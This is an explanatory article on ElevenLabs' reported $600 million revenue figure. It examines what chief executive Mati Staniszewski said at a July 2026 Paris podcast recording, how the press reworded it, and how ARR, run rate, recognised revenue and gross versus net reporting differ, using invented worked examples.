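# ElevenLabs' reported $600 million in revenue: what its chief executive said in Paris and how to judge the figure

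## What ElevenLabs sells and how it is paid

ElevenLabs is a private company that makes software for producing and understanding speech. Mati Staniszewski, its chief executive, and Piotr Dąbkowski founded it in 2022. Its first public product, released in early 2023, turned written text into spoken audio (text-to-speech). The company has since added dubbing, music, transcription and voice agents, programs that hold a spoken conversation and can act on it, for example by answering a support call. In July 2026 the host of an on-stage interview in Paris put the company's revenue at about $600 million a year, and Staniszewski did not dispute it, according to TNW's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs* (2026). ElevenLabs publishes no group accounts, so judging that number has to start from what customers buy and when they pay for it.

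The founders met at high school in Warsaw. Before ElevenLabs, Staniszewski worked at the data-analysis company Palantir and Dąbkowski at Google, as Observer (2026) notes. Staniszewski told the origin story in Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, a podcast interview with one of the company's investors. In Poland a single narrator reads every part in a foreign film, men and women alike, in a monotone, and the two thought software could do better. They had already built a weekend project in early 2021 that analysed how people spoke and gave them tips. In late 2022 a small group of users, many of them book authors, tried a beta version with a text box about as long as a tweet. One author pasted an entire book into it and uploaded the result to an audiobook platform, where listeners took the narrator for a human and left good reviews. (This is a founder's anecdote, told to a backer,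 but it does fit what the company sold first.)

Large companies approached ElevenLabs soon after the launch, when it had engineers and researchers but no salespeople. Li (2025), in *Where you build is who you are*, an essay for the venture firm and ElevenLabs investor Andreessen Horowitz, writes that Staniszewski first had the engineers sell, then gave that up and created jobs that were four-fifths sales. The company has had two kinds of customer ever since. Self-serve customers are people and small firms who sign up online and pay listed prices. Enterprise customers are large organisations, which usually negotiate. By September 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) had a staff of 800.

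### What a buyer does with each product

ElevenLabs groups its products under three names. One of them, ElevenCreative, is for people who make recordings. Publishers Weekly describes two options for an author with a finished book. The author can upload an e-book for free and have the software convert it to audio for sale on ElevenLabs' own listening app. The author then receives 60% of direct sales and a small payment per hour streamed, and any income from this option has to come from listeners. Or the author can use a paid suite to choose the narrators, add a cast of voices or clone a voice (make a software copy of a particular person's), and spend perhaps $100 to $200 on the whole book.

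The same tools dub videos into other languages while keeping the original speaker's voice, and generate sound effects, images, video and music. Music required permission from the record industry, and Li quotes Staniszewski as saying that the agreement took 18 months. ElevenLabs also runs a marketplace where voice actors license their voices, and it pays them part of its revenue from the creative side when customers use those voices.

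ElevenAgents is for businesses that want software to answer or place calls. The business writes the agent's instructions, picks a voice and a language model, uploads reference documents, and connects the agent to a phone line and to its own systems, such as an order database. It can then test the agent, search transcripts of its calls and compare two versions on live traffic. ElevenLabs said in September 2026 that it had launched 10 million agents. That number is a poor guide to revenue because creating an agent is free, and charges begin with the calls, according to ElevenLabs' *How much does ElevenAgents cost?*

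ElevenAPI is for developers. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, so a developer's app can send ElevenLabs a paragraph of text and get back an audio file without the app's users seeing an ElevenLabs screen. One part of it, Speech Engine, suits a company that wants to add a voice to its existing text chatbot. ElevenLabs handles the listening and speaking, and the customer runs the language model on its own servers.

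### One call to a voice agent

Not all the software used in a call belongs to ElevenLabs. The company's *ElevenAgents* documentation lists four components: speech recognition, a language model, text-to-speech, and a turn-taking model that handles the timing. In *Interaction models*, an article on the company's website, Jack Limebear follows them through a support call in which the caller asks whether an order has shipped.

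The caller's voice streams to ElevenLabs. A transcription model called Scribe turns it into text with a delay of about 150 milliseconds.

Meanwhile, the turn-taking system detects whether the caller has finished. With a simple timer, the agent either interrupts people while they think or waits too long before every answer. ElevenLabs' system uses the caller's words as well as the pauses, so it treats "or is it still processing?" as the end of a question. It also picks up filler sounds such as "um", according to The Decoder's *Elevenlabs' new AI voice system enables smoother interactions through real-time analysis*, and leaves time for a caller who has stopped to look something up. A business can choose how quickly the agent responds. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* guide recommends the patient setting for collecting phone numbers and addresses, where people pause a lot.

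Next, the transcribed question goes to a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. The model also receives the conversation so far, the business's instructions and the caller's order record, which the agent has fetched from the business's database. It uses all of this to write a reply about the order. To save time, the system can start this step during a silence, before it is certain that the caller has finished. ElevenLabs' *Interaction models for natural human AI communication* describes this as speculative turn-taking.

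Last, text-to-speech reads the reply aloud. It can start once it has enough words and a comma, so the caller hears the opening while the language model is still producing the rest. The fastest voice model that Limebear describes takes under 75 milliseconds, excluding network delays. If the language model is slow, the agent can fill the gap with "Let me think". The agent stops and listens if the caller talks over it, unless the business has switched interruptions off, as it might for a legal disclaimer.

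ElevenLabs depends on other companies most often for the language model step. Its *Models* page lists dozens of models from the AI labs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with a handful of other developers' models, which ElevenLabs runs on infrastructure it manages. Customers can also use their own models. If the chosen model fails during a call, the agent tries a sequence of substitutes. ElevenLabs' published default sequence includes only models from the same three labs.

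ElevenLabs charges for a voice call by the length of the connection, with a 95% discount on silences longer than ten seconds, and bills for the language model separately. For outside models, it charges the provider's published rate with no markup. On a call that uses a Google or OpenAI model, ElevenLabs therefore has to make its profit from the per-minute charge, because roughly all of the language-model charge goes to the supplier.

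On 20 October 2026, after the Paris interview, ElevenLabs launched Eleven Realtime, a pair of models that take in speech and produce speech directly, as an alternative to the four-part chain of separate models. The company's documentation offers both designs, so Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis* seems premature in treating the chain as obsolete. In the Sequoia interview, Staniszewski had said he expected a single model to be quicker and somewhat more expressive, and the chain to be more reliable. The Realtime models use only ElevenLabs' own technology, so a customer who switches to them no longer has to choose an outside language model for the conversation.

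In November 2026 the company previewed Interaction Engine, a second way to lower the cost of a call. CIOL's *ElevenLabs Expands Its AI Agents With Memory and Automation* (2026) says the system picks a cheap model for an order-status question and a stronger one for a messy refund dispute. ElevenLabs gave no independent figures for the savings. Neither product was on sale in July, so the revenue discussed in Paris came from the older arrangement.

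### Three ways to pay

The oldest and simplest way is a subscription. The customer pays a fixed amount each month or year, from $6 to $990 a month at the late-2026 list prices, and gets a monthly allowance of credits, the company's unit of use. ElevenLabs used to call credits "characters", after the characters of text that customers turned into speech, but the number a task uses now depends on the product and the model. Under the rules in ElevenLabs' *Billing* guide, up to two months' worth of unused credits carry over unless the customer cancels or downgrades. A cancellation takes effect at the end of the current billing cycle, and refunds are available only within 14 days and only to a customer who has used no credits in that period. A subscriber who forgets about the service for a month therefore still pays for that month.

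ElevenLabs introduced prepaid credits for self-serve developers in May 2026 under the name Pay As You Go. It also cut prices by up to 55% for text-to-speech and up to 20% for agents, according to Mulliner in *We’ve lowered API & Agents pricing and introduced pay as you go*. Customers load at least $5 onto an account and draw down the balance as they use the service. Those who also have a subscription use up their plan's credits first. The service stops when the balance reaches zero, unless the customer has set up automatic top-ups, and no debt builds up. The money is non-refundable and the credits expire 12 months after purchase, according to ElevenLabs' *Pay As You Go* guide.

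Stripe, the payments company that runs this billing, announced the change as a way to tie ElevenLabs' revenue to product use and to the cost of running the models. Stripe was promoting its own service, but the description is fair. Prepaid revenue rises and falls with use, and a customer who loses interest can stop topping up without having to cancel a subscription.

The third way customers pay is through enterprise contracts, in which they negotiate the price, the volume discount and terms such as data protection and guaranteed service levels. They receive credits monthly or, on an annual plan, can take the whole year's allocation at the start. They cannot use Pay As You Go, but if they run out of credits they can keep using the service and pay for the excess, normally at the end of the billing cycle, or at once if the extra charges exceed twice the monthly subscription fee. An enterprise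 bill can therefore have a committed part, which ElevenLabs can count on for the length of the contract, and a part that varies with call volume. Stripe's software handles these customers' invoices too, along with the accrual accounting that assigns each payment to a month.

### Four measures of the same business

With three kinds of payment arriving on different schedules, "revenue" can mean several things. Four terms cover most of what follows.

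Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the payments that a company, at a given moment, expects to recur. It does not measure the money earned over the past year.

A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, whether or not anyone has contracted to repeat it.

Recognised revenue is the amount a company records under accounting rules for goods and services it delivered in a given period. When a customer prepays for credits, the company receives the cash first and recognises the revenue as the customer uses them.

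Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the service, such as computing and fees for other companies' models. If the company passes a model's cost on to customers without markup and counts the charge as its own revenue, its gross margin falls, because revenue and costs rise by the same amount.

An invented company shows how far apart these figures can be. It sells one subscription plan at $100 a month and has 40 subscribers from July to December, then 100 from January to June. In June it also starts selling prepaid credits, and customers buy $5,000 worth and use $2,000 worth before the month ends. Its direct costs for the twelve months are $34,400.

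| Measure at the end of June | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARR | 100 subscribers × $100 × 12 | $120,000 |
| Run rate, from June | ($10,000 subscriptions + $2,000 credits used) × 12 | $144,000 |
| Recognised revenue, past 12 months | (6 × $4,000) + (6 × $10,000) + $2,000 | $86,000 |
| Gross margin, past 12 months | ($86,000 − $34,400) ÷ $86,000 | 60% |

The remaining $3,000 of prepaid credits is cash in the bank and appears in none of the four rows. The run rate is the highest figure because it assumes that June's credit use will repeat eleven more times. ARR excludes the credits in this example but still exceeds recognised revenue by $34,000, almost entirely because the company had fewer subscribers in its first six months. The faster a company grows, the wider that gap becomes. If the company were losing subscribers, ARR would eventually fall below recognised revenue.

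## What Staniszewski said in Paris and how it was reported

Staniszewski gave the interview on 8 July 2026 at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference at the Louvre in Paris. Jason Calacanis, a host of the American business and technology podcast All-In, interviewed him for a live recording of the show. RAISE Summit's session page, *ALL IN Podcast*, lists Staniszewski and four other guests for a slot from 5:20 to 7:00 in the evening. ElevenLabs also had a stand at the summit and promoted the interview on the web page where it invited potential customers to book meetings, so Staniszewski was on stage partly to win customers.

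TNW published its report the same day. The podcast episode did not come out until 13 July, so TNW's reporter could not check the report against it, which may explain some of the slips. The episode includes only two of the interviews, and Staniszewski's fills roughly the first half hour.

### The revenue exchange

The written record of the exchange is an automatic transcript, StationLM's *The Trillion-Dollar Industries AI Is Disrupting* (2026), which labels Calacanis as speaker A and Staniszewski as speaker B. The transcript misspells an advertiser's name and, in a passage about product managers, seems to put Calacanis's question and Staniszewski's answer under one letter. The labels are therefore weak evidence of who said a particular sentence, and the surrounding conversation is also needed to identify the speaker.

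Calacanis begins with $350 million "in what, two or three years" and says he is now hearing "5 or 600 million". He then asks Staniszewski how revenue has grown since the first release, and guesses that the product has been on the market for 40 or 50 months. Of the revenue figures Calacanis mentions, only the $600 million was new. In June, StartupCafe's *Statul polonez investește 11 milioane dolari în startup-ul ElevenLabs* had put recurring revenue at $350 million at the end of 2025 and $500 million four months later.

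Staniszewski begins his answer with "Spot on", which might refer to the months or the money, or might just be filler. He then mentions the founding and the first release. From there, he says, it took about 20 months to reach the first $100 million "in ARR", about ten more to reach 200 and another five to reach 300, where the company ended 2025. He finishes with "now we are at 600". Calacanis replies that $600 million in revenue is extraordinary and asks how many people work there. Staniszewski answers the question about staff and does not comment on the word "revenue".

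It is hard to see how anyone but Staniszewski could have spoken the line about 600. It comes at the end of an unbroken account of the company's history, told as "we", and Calacanis responds by telling him "You're at $600 million". A mishearing by the software is unlikely too, since the number turns up on both sides of the exchange. (Anyone who wants to check can find the line about a minute and a half into the episode.)

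TNW reported that Calacanis put the run rate near $600 million and that Staniszewski did not dispute it. That understates what Staniszewski said. Calacanis offered a range, and Staniszewski chose the top of it and stated it as fact.

Staniszewski was less explicit about the measure. He said "ARR" once, about the first $100 million, and never applied it to the $600 million. He probably meant it to cover every milestone he listed, since switching measures partway through would have misled his audience. StationLM's own summary of the episode also calls the $600 million figure ARR. But the transcript alone doesn't confirm this, so a careful writer relying on it would present ARR as an interpretation of his answer.

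### How ARR became annual revenue

The number hardly moved between the stage and the article. Its description changed several times on the same day.

| Who | Wording | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Calacanis, asking | "5 or 600 million" | Revenue of some kind |
| Staniszewski | "now we are at 600" | ARR, if the label from his first milestone carries over |
| Calacanis, replying | "$600 million in revenue" | Revenue of some kind |
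| TNW, body of the report | "current run rate near $600m" | Run rate |
| TNW, introduction | "$600m in annual revenue" | A year's revenue |

Calacanis was talking loosely, as people do on stage. "Run rate" seems to be TNW's own term, since neither man uses it in the transcript. It is a fair paraphrase for a general reader, though a looser measure than ARR. The introduction is more misleading, because a reader who sees "annual revenue" will assume that ElevenLabs took in $600 million over a year, when Staniszewski had just told the audience that the company was at half that level in December.

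The introduction also says that ElevenLabs got there "in under three years". Early 2023 to July 2026 is about 41 months, and the time since the company's founding is longer still. The error probably comes from Staniszewski's own list. His 20, ten and five months add up to 35, just under three years, but that is how long the company took to reach $300 million. TNW seems to have combined the later total with the earlier time. Calacanis's "two or three years" may have contributed, although he was talking about $350 million. The body of TNW's report gives the milestones correctly.

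Staniszewski listed the revenue levels the company had reached, first $100 million, then $200 million, then $300 million. A listener could also go wrong by adding them together, which gives $600 million in the same 35 months. StationLM's summary shortens the list in a way that invites this mistake. Summify's *The Trillion-Dollar Industries AI Is Disrupting*, another machine-written summary of the episode, does place the $600 million at the end of 2025. If that were right, ElevenLabs' revenue would not have grown in the first half of 2026, whereas by Staniszewski's account it doubled in about six months.

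### The payments to AI labs

TNW's report ends by stating that ElevenLabs "ships tens of millions of dollars a year" to the labs that compete with it. The figure came from Calacanis, who pressed Staniszewski on why the company did not offer its own language model and remarked that it must be sending tens of millions a year to the developers of the leading models. Staniszewski replied, "Should be good amount", and praised those companies as partners.

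With that, Staniszewski conceded that the sum is not trivial, but he did not confirm the figure or say what the payments are for. His next remarks referred back to a passage about how his own staff use AI tools, so he may have meant the company's internal spending as well as the models that run inside customers' voice agents. This exchange is therefore not enough evidence to treat the number as a cost of ElevenLabs' revenue.

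TNW credited the revenue figure to Calacanis, although Staniszewski had stated it himself. It also reported the payments as fact, even though only Calacanis had put a number on them.

### Poland's stake

TNW also describes ElevenLabs as "part-owned by Poland", which is true but suggests a larger stake than Poland holds. The shareholder is Vinci, an investment firm owned by BGK, Poland's state development bank. On 17 June 2026 Vinci announced that it had invested $11 million, about 42 million zloty, in ElevenLabs. Zawiślińska (2026) reports in *Ponad 40 mln zł od państwowego funduszu dla ElevenLabs* that the money went into an extension of ElevenLabs' February funding round, which valued the company at $11 billion. Greenberg Traurig (2026), the law firm that advised Vinci, gives the same sum and valuation.

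Dividing $11 million by $11 billion gives 0.1%, the figure the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita printed in *BGK inwestuje w ElevenLabs. Ma powstać centrum sztucznej inteligencji AI Lab Poland*. This is an estimate that assumes Vinci paid the February price. *Poland invests $11m in ElevenLabs to develop Polish AI hub* (2026), from Notes from Poland, reports that BGK has not disclosed the size of its holding. The stake could be much larger only if Vinci paid a far lower price. At the February price, a 1% stake would have cost $110 million, or roughly 400 million zloty, more than a third of all the money Vinci manages.

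The phrase may go back to ElevenLabs itself, whose announcement, *Poland invests in ElevenLabs*, opens by saying that the Polish government "has taken a stake". The Next Web's *Poland bought a stake in ElevenLabs to grow its next AI champion* had been more careful in June, saying that an investment of this size bought symbolism rather than influence. Andrzej Domański, the Polish finance minister, likewise said the sum mattered less than the signal that the state wanted to support Polish companies, Rzeczpospolita reported. The investment came with a programme called AI Lab Poland, which is to offer young companies funding, mentoring and contacts. ElevenLabs planned to raise its Warsaw staff from 60 to more than 200 and was considering a share listing there as well as abroad.

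Vinci, a state investor, may well have seen ElevenLabs' accounts before it invested, but the public documents do not include any accounts to support the company's revenue figures. Greenberg Traurig's notice gives ElevenLabs' "projected annual revenue" as $500 million, which sounds like a forecast for the year. The amount matches the recurring revenue that StartupCafe reported for the end of April, so the lawyers probably reworded an ARR figure, much as TNW did three weeks later.

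Alongside the growth in revenue, TNW reports that ElevenLabs was recently in talks at a $22 billion valuation. The talks were about a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees, so the money goes to staff rather than the company. *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark* (Stan, 2026) described the talks as preliminary five days before the interview, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The price at that stage was a proposal. It shows what some investors might pay for shares based on the company's prospects, but it cannot confirm what customers were paying in July.

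### What else he claimed on stage

Staniszewski spent the rest of the half hour explaining the growth and arguing that it would continue. He gave little evidence for most of his claims, which is normal for a podcast, but several of them are relevant to the revenue figure.

According to the transcript, he said that the biggest source of recent growth was "enterprises sales team", which could mean large customers or the ElevenLabs staff who sell to them. TNW reported the phrase as "enterprises and sales teams". Either way, he was saying that large organisations drove the growth, helped by voice agents that had become much more reliable over the previous 12 months, especially the last six. He gave no revenue breakdown to support this.

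Staniszewski said the company had 600 people, mostly in teams of five to ten, with engineers even in the legal and recruitment departments. He added that it had never employed product managers, who decide what to build next at most software companies, and that all of its first ten employees were still there. These claims are about efficiency as much as culture, because a company that really can grow this fast with small teams should have lower staff costs than its rivals.

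Staniszewski said that ElevenLabs had beaten the AI labs at generating speech, transcribing it, timing the turns in a conversation and making music. He said this was because a model's design matters more than its size in audio, and because more than 1,000 contractors label the company's training recordings. He also pointed to products built for particular industries, such as banking and healthcare. He cited no test results for any of these claims.

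Calacanis brought up his own experiences with voice cloning. A year or two earlier, a stranger had used ElevenLabs to copy his voice for a channel of joke-telling dogs. When his own staff later tried to clone it to correct mistakes in advertisements, the software blocked them until he took part himself. This suggests that the controls had tightened, but two anecdotes are limited evidence.

Staniszewski then described the safeguards, which TNW overstated by writing that the company "moderates everything it generates". In the transcript, he says that ElevenLabs can *trace* everything it generates, so that it can act when necessary, and that a separate system checks text and voices and can block attempted scams or unauthorised commercial use. Tracing helps to find a culprit after a fake has circulated but does not stop the fake, which would matter to a customer such as a bank worried about fraud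 in its own name.

### How firmly the figure is his

Staniszewski later removed most of the doubt about which measure he meant. In late September he told the technology site TechCrunch that ElevenLabs' ARR was $600 million, according to Wprost's *Mati Staniszewski z Eleven Labs zdradził nad czym pracuje*.

The September statement creates a small puzzle of its own, because the number had not changed in about eleven weeks, at a company that had supposedly just doubled in six months. TNW itself later attached the figure to the later date. Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, wrote in November that ARR had reached $700 million, up from the $600 million that the company reported in September. (The $700 million came from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, and ElevenLabs declined to comment.)

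Rounding is probably a good part of the explanation. Hypothetical ARRs of $560 million in July and $640 million in September would both come out as "600" in conversation. Staniszewski had rounded elsewhere in the same answer, saying that the company closed 2025 at 300, when Observer had reported more than $330 million. He may also have been repeating an old number in September, or growth may have slowed. We can't tell which from the Paris interview.

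On 8 July 2026, Staniszewski put ElevenLabs' revenue at about $600 million. Judging by the September interview, he almost certainly meant ARR. He did not say that the company had earned $600 million in a year, nor did he say when the figure was measured or which payments it included.

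## What a $600 million ARR figure measures

An ARR of $600 million means that in early July ElevenLabs had about $50 million a month of business that it expected to continue. Multiplying the monthly amount by twelve is easy, but deciding which payments to count is hard, and two honest companies with identical customers can get quite different answers.

### From a customer's bill to ARR

Companies usually calculate ARR by multiplying the past month's subscription revenue by 12, as Palazzolo explains in *AI Startups’ Revenue Disclosures Get Worse*, an article for the technology news site The Information. An ElevenLabs customer on the $990 monthly plan would add $11,880 to ARR, and a customer who pays yearly would add the yearly price.

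Even in this simple case, ARR relies on the assumption that monthly revenue will hold steady, although a monthly subscriber can leave at the next billing date. For a large group of subscribers, the assumption may be reasonable if new customers replace the ones who leave. It fails when cancellations outnumber sign-ups, and a single month's ARR doesn't show whether that will happen.

Prepaid credits are harder to count. A customer who buys them hasn't committed to buying more, so a strict company would leave them out of ARR. A looser one would take the value of the credits customers used in the past month and multiply it by 12. The loosest would do the same with the credits customers bought that month, which is hard to defend when a balance can last a year.

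Enterprise customers who use more than their plan allows pose a similar problem, because ARR could include only their committed fee or the whole of June's bill. The bill alone doesn't show whether the extra use will continue. It probably will for a bank whose support calls exceed its allowance every month, but probably not for a retailer that ran one big telephone campaign in June.

In a pilot, a customer tries the product before committing to it. Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* puts revenue from experimental AI projects in a separate category until it converts to ARR. The investment firm expects projects to be more likely to convert when the customer is building an agent for its own customers than when it is testing a tool for its staff, because internal projects often stall. By that reasoning, a pilot of an ElevenLabs support agent has decent prospects, but its revenue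 would not count as ARR until it converts.

Some companies also count contracts that customers have signed but not yet started to use. This is called contracted ARR, or CARR. Palazzolo notes in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* that some AI startups pitch investors on contracted ARR, and some on their sales pipeline. Contracted ARR is a fair figure to report if the company labels it, but calling it ARR is misleading.

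TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026) gives an example of how contracted ARR can mislead even when the contract is real. A startup offers big discounts for the first two years of a three-year deal and counts the value of all three years. If the customer pays $20,000 in each of the first two years and $110,000 in the third, the average is $50,000 a year, but the customer is paying $20,000 now and may leave before the price rises.

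The table applies a cautious method and a generous one to five invented customers at the end of June.

| Customer in June | Cautious ARR | Generous ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly plan at $100 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Bought $1,200 of credits, used $100 | $0 | $14,400 |
| Contract at $10,000 a month, plus $4,000 of extra use | $120,000 | $168,000 |
| Pilot at $5,000 a month | $0 | $60,000 |
| Signed at $8,000 a month, starting in October | $0 | $96,000 |
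| Total | $121,200 | $339,600 |

The generous total is 2.8 times the cautious one. That ratio depends entirely on the invented mix of customers, and the two totals would be almost the same for a company with mostly ordinary subscriptions. Multiplying the revenue recognised in June by 12 gives a plain run rate of $230,400.

### The dispute over 11x

Pilots were central to a public argument in March 2025, when TechCrunch published an investigation of 11x, a startup that sells AI software for finding and contacting potential customers. According to Product Geeks, 11x required companies that wanted a pilot to sign a one-year contract with a break clause, typically at three months, which let them leave if they disliked the product.

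Current and former employees told TechCrunch that 11x then calculated ARR from the full year and did not separate trials from long-term customers. If ten customers signed such pilots at a hypothetical $5,000 a month, they would add $600,000 to ARR on the day they signed. If seven left at the three-month break, the remaining ARR would be $180,000, and each of the seven would have paid $15,000 instead of $60,000.

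Former employees and a prospective customer said the arrangement worked as a trial, and most people would not expect "recurring revenue" to include trials. At least three employees said they had left over tactics they considered shady. Counting the full year does have some justification, because the customer signed for twelve months and has to act to leave.

The investigation also found that 11x's website still listed the software company Airtable as a customer in late March, although the product had never gone into production there. 11x said it had promptly removed names when asked, and it blamed human error for the exceptions. Other customers were real, and two, Pleo and Rho, confirmed that they used its products.

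OnlyCFO's *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, a commentary by a finance writer, calls the ARR accusation the most serious one against 11x and says it could amount to fraud if the company meant to deceive its investors. It adds that many companies are in a similar position. Intent to deceive seems the right test, because investors who don't know about the break clauses can't discount the figure and will overpay. For an ElevenLabs enterprise contract, the equivalent question is how soon the customer can leave without paying for the rest of the term.

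### Whether ElevenLabs has defined its ARR

ElevenLabs does not appear to have published a definition of ARR. When ElevenLabs (2026) announced in May that it had passed $500 million, it used the term three times without spelling it out or explaining the calculation.

ARR can stand for annual recurring revenue or annualized run rate. Stripe, which runs ElevenLabs' billing, publishes a separate guide to each: *What is annual recurring revenue (ARR)?* and *What is annualized run rate (ARR)?* Its announcement about ElevenLabs' new billing used "annual recurring revenue". Staniszewski supplied a quotation for that announcement, so he presumably had no objection to the wording. However, the term doesn't specify which payments ElevenLabs treats as recurring.

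Staniszewski discussed the business model at more length in April on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. According to Video Highlight's summary of the episode, *The world of voice AI, with Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs*, the self-serve and enterprise businesses both drove ARR above $450 million. The summary also describes customers who start small and buy more as their use grows. ElevenLabs therefore seems to count self-serve plans in ARR and may also count growing use by existing customers, though the summary doesn't define ARR either.

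The gap became more important in May, when ElevenLabs introduced prepaid credits for self-serve developers. A developer who replaced a $99-a-month subscription with the same monthly spending on credits would lower a strict ARR figure by $1,188 but leave a run rate unchanged. The launch fell between the $500 million and $600 million announcements, so part of the last $100 million could depend on how ElevenLabs counted credits. Outsiders can't tell how much, or even whether the choice raised the total.

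Investors in the February funding round may well have received a definition of ARR along with the figures. ElevenLabs' announcement lists BlackRock, Wellington and other large institutions among the new shareholders, and firms like these normally ask for one. Their willingness to invest is mild reassurance that the number has a coherent basis, though it doesn't show outsiders what that basis is.

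### How much revenue ElevenLabs had probably booked

ElevenLabs started the year much smaller, so $600 million of ARR in July does not mean it had earned $300 million in the first half of the year, however ARR is defined.

A few dated ARR figures are enough for a rough conversion to revenue. ElevenLabs announced ARR of $350 million for the end of 2025 and just over $500 million for the end of April, and its chief executive gave a figure of about $600 million for 8 July in the Paris interview. *ElevenLabs*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates about $450 million for the end of March. The illustration below assumes that ARR rose in a straight line between those dates and that ElevenLabs recognised one-twelfth of its ARR as revenue each month.

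Revenue for each period is the average ARR multiplied by the number of months and divided by 12. The ARR at the end of June has to be estimated. Assuming ARR rose in a straight line from $500 million on 30 April to $600 million on 8 July, 61 of the 69 days had passed by 30 June, so ARR would have been $500 million + ($100 million × 61 ÷ 69), or about $588 million.

| Period in 2026 | ARR, start to end | Average ARR | Calculation | Revenue |
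|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $350m to $450m | $400m | $400m × 3 ÷ 12 | $100m |
| April | $450m to $500m | $475m | $475m × 1 ÷ 12 | $40m |
| May and June | $500m to $588m | $544m | $544m × 2 ÷ 12 | $91m |
| First half | | | | about $230m |

Real growth is less even than this. First-half revenue would have been about $208 million if all the growth in each period had come on its last day, and about $252 million if it had all come on the first day, which is still well short of $300 million. Sacra dates the $600 million to June instead of July, but moving it to 30 June adds only about $1 million to the total.

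The same method gives a rough estimate of ElevenLabs' revenue over a full year, which is what TNW's phrase "annual revenue" suggests. Staniszewski's milestones put ARR at about $200 million five months before the end of 2025. If ARR was slightly lower in July and rose steadily from $200 million to $350 million over those five months, revenue for the second half of 2025 was about $130 million. Adding the $230 million estimated for the first half of 2026 gives about $360 million for the twelve months to June 2026, or three-fifths of the figure in TNW's introduction. This estimate is less reliable than the first-half one because the 2025 dates come from round numbers that Staniszewski recalled on stage.

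Like TNW, Music Business Worldwide uses the phrase in its headline, *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*, but its opening sentence correctly gives the $500 million as annual recurring revenue.

Gaps of this size are normal at companies growing this fast, and both figures can be right. The AI lab Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential copy of the filing for Anthropic's planned share listing, reported recognised revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for the whole of that year, about half the run rate.

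In autumn 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was still nearly double its revenue for the previous twelve months. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the three months and about $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Multiplying the quarterly figure by four gives about $67 billion a year.

The assumption most likely to be wrong for ElevenLabs is that a twelfth of ARR turns into revenue each month. Recognised revenue was lower than the estimate if the company's ARR includes contracts that have not gone live, and higher if it leaves out prepaid credits or extra use.

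### Whether pass-through payments count in full

When part of a customer's payment goes directly to another company, the seller can report the whole payment (gross reporting) or only the part it keeps (net reporting). This choice affects both ARR and recognised revenue.

In the best-known recent case, news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion in September 2026, but in October it turned out to be about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026, Axios) traced the difference to sales through cloud companies, which resell access to AI models. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's,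 and the larger number reached the press without that explanation.

Accounts differ on who grossed up the revenue figure. Mills' sources described figures shared with investors, who wanted a direct comparison. Reuters' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*, relaying the Financial Times, attributes the attempt at a comparison to OpenAI's own investors. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) adds that CNBC had reported the earlier figure as $68 billion, and that a person familiar with the matter told the network it included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia. The drop between September and October came from how revenue was counted, not from customers paying less.

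Under accounting rules, a company that is the "principal" in a sale reports gross revenue, and one that is the "agent" reports net. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the test is largely who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, so neither lab is necessarily wrong.

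The effect can be large or small depending on how much the seller keeps. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through cloud marketplaces in 2025 and paid roughly $351 million of it back in fees, or 16 cents on the dollar, by Reuters' analysis. Deducting those fees would lower its 2025 revenue by a little under 8%. OpenAI keeps far less of some partner sales. Semafor reported that when a customer buys $1 of use through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts its 20-cent cut. At that rate, $5 billion of net revenue becomes $25 billion gross, which is how one accounting choice could add $20 billion to the total. (The real percentages vary between partners, so this is only a sketch.)

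ElevenLabs faces the same choice whenever a customer's voice agent runs on another company's language model, a charge it passes on without markup. Suppose a customer pays $1.30 for a call, including 30 cents for the outside model, and ElevenLabs spends another 40 cents on its own computing.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the call | $1.30 | $1.00 |
| Direct costs | $0.70 | $0.40 |
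| Gross profit | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Gross margin | 46% | 60% |

Profit is the same in both columns, but gross reporting makes the company look bigger and less profitable per dollar of revenue than net reporting does. If a customer brings its own model and pays the supplier directly, ElevenLabs would record $1.00 of revenue under either method.

Under McKenna's test, there is a fair case for counting the fees gross, because ElevenLabs runs the whole call, sends the bill, and switches to a substitute if the chosen model fails. But the customer usually picks the model by name and pays exactly what the supplier charges, which makes ElevenLabs look more like a collector of the supplier's fee. The company hasn't said which method it uses, or whether it includes the fees in ARR at all.

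Net reporting would probably lower the total only modestly. If outside models accounted for a hypothetical $50 million of the $600 million, the net figure would be $550 million. Payments to voice actors raise the same issue on a smaller scale. TNW reported that ElevenLabs had paid them more than $22 million in total, but that sum built up over several years, so it can't account for much of a single year's revenue.

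### What regulators ask of listed companies

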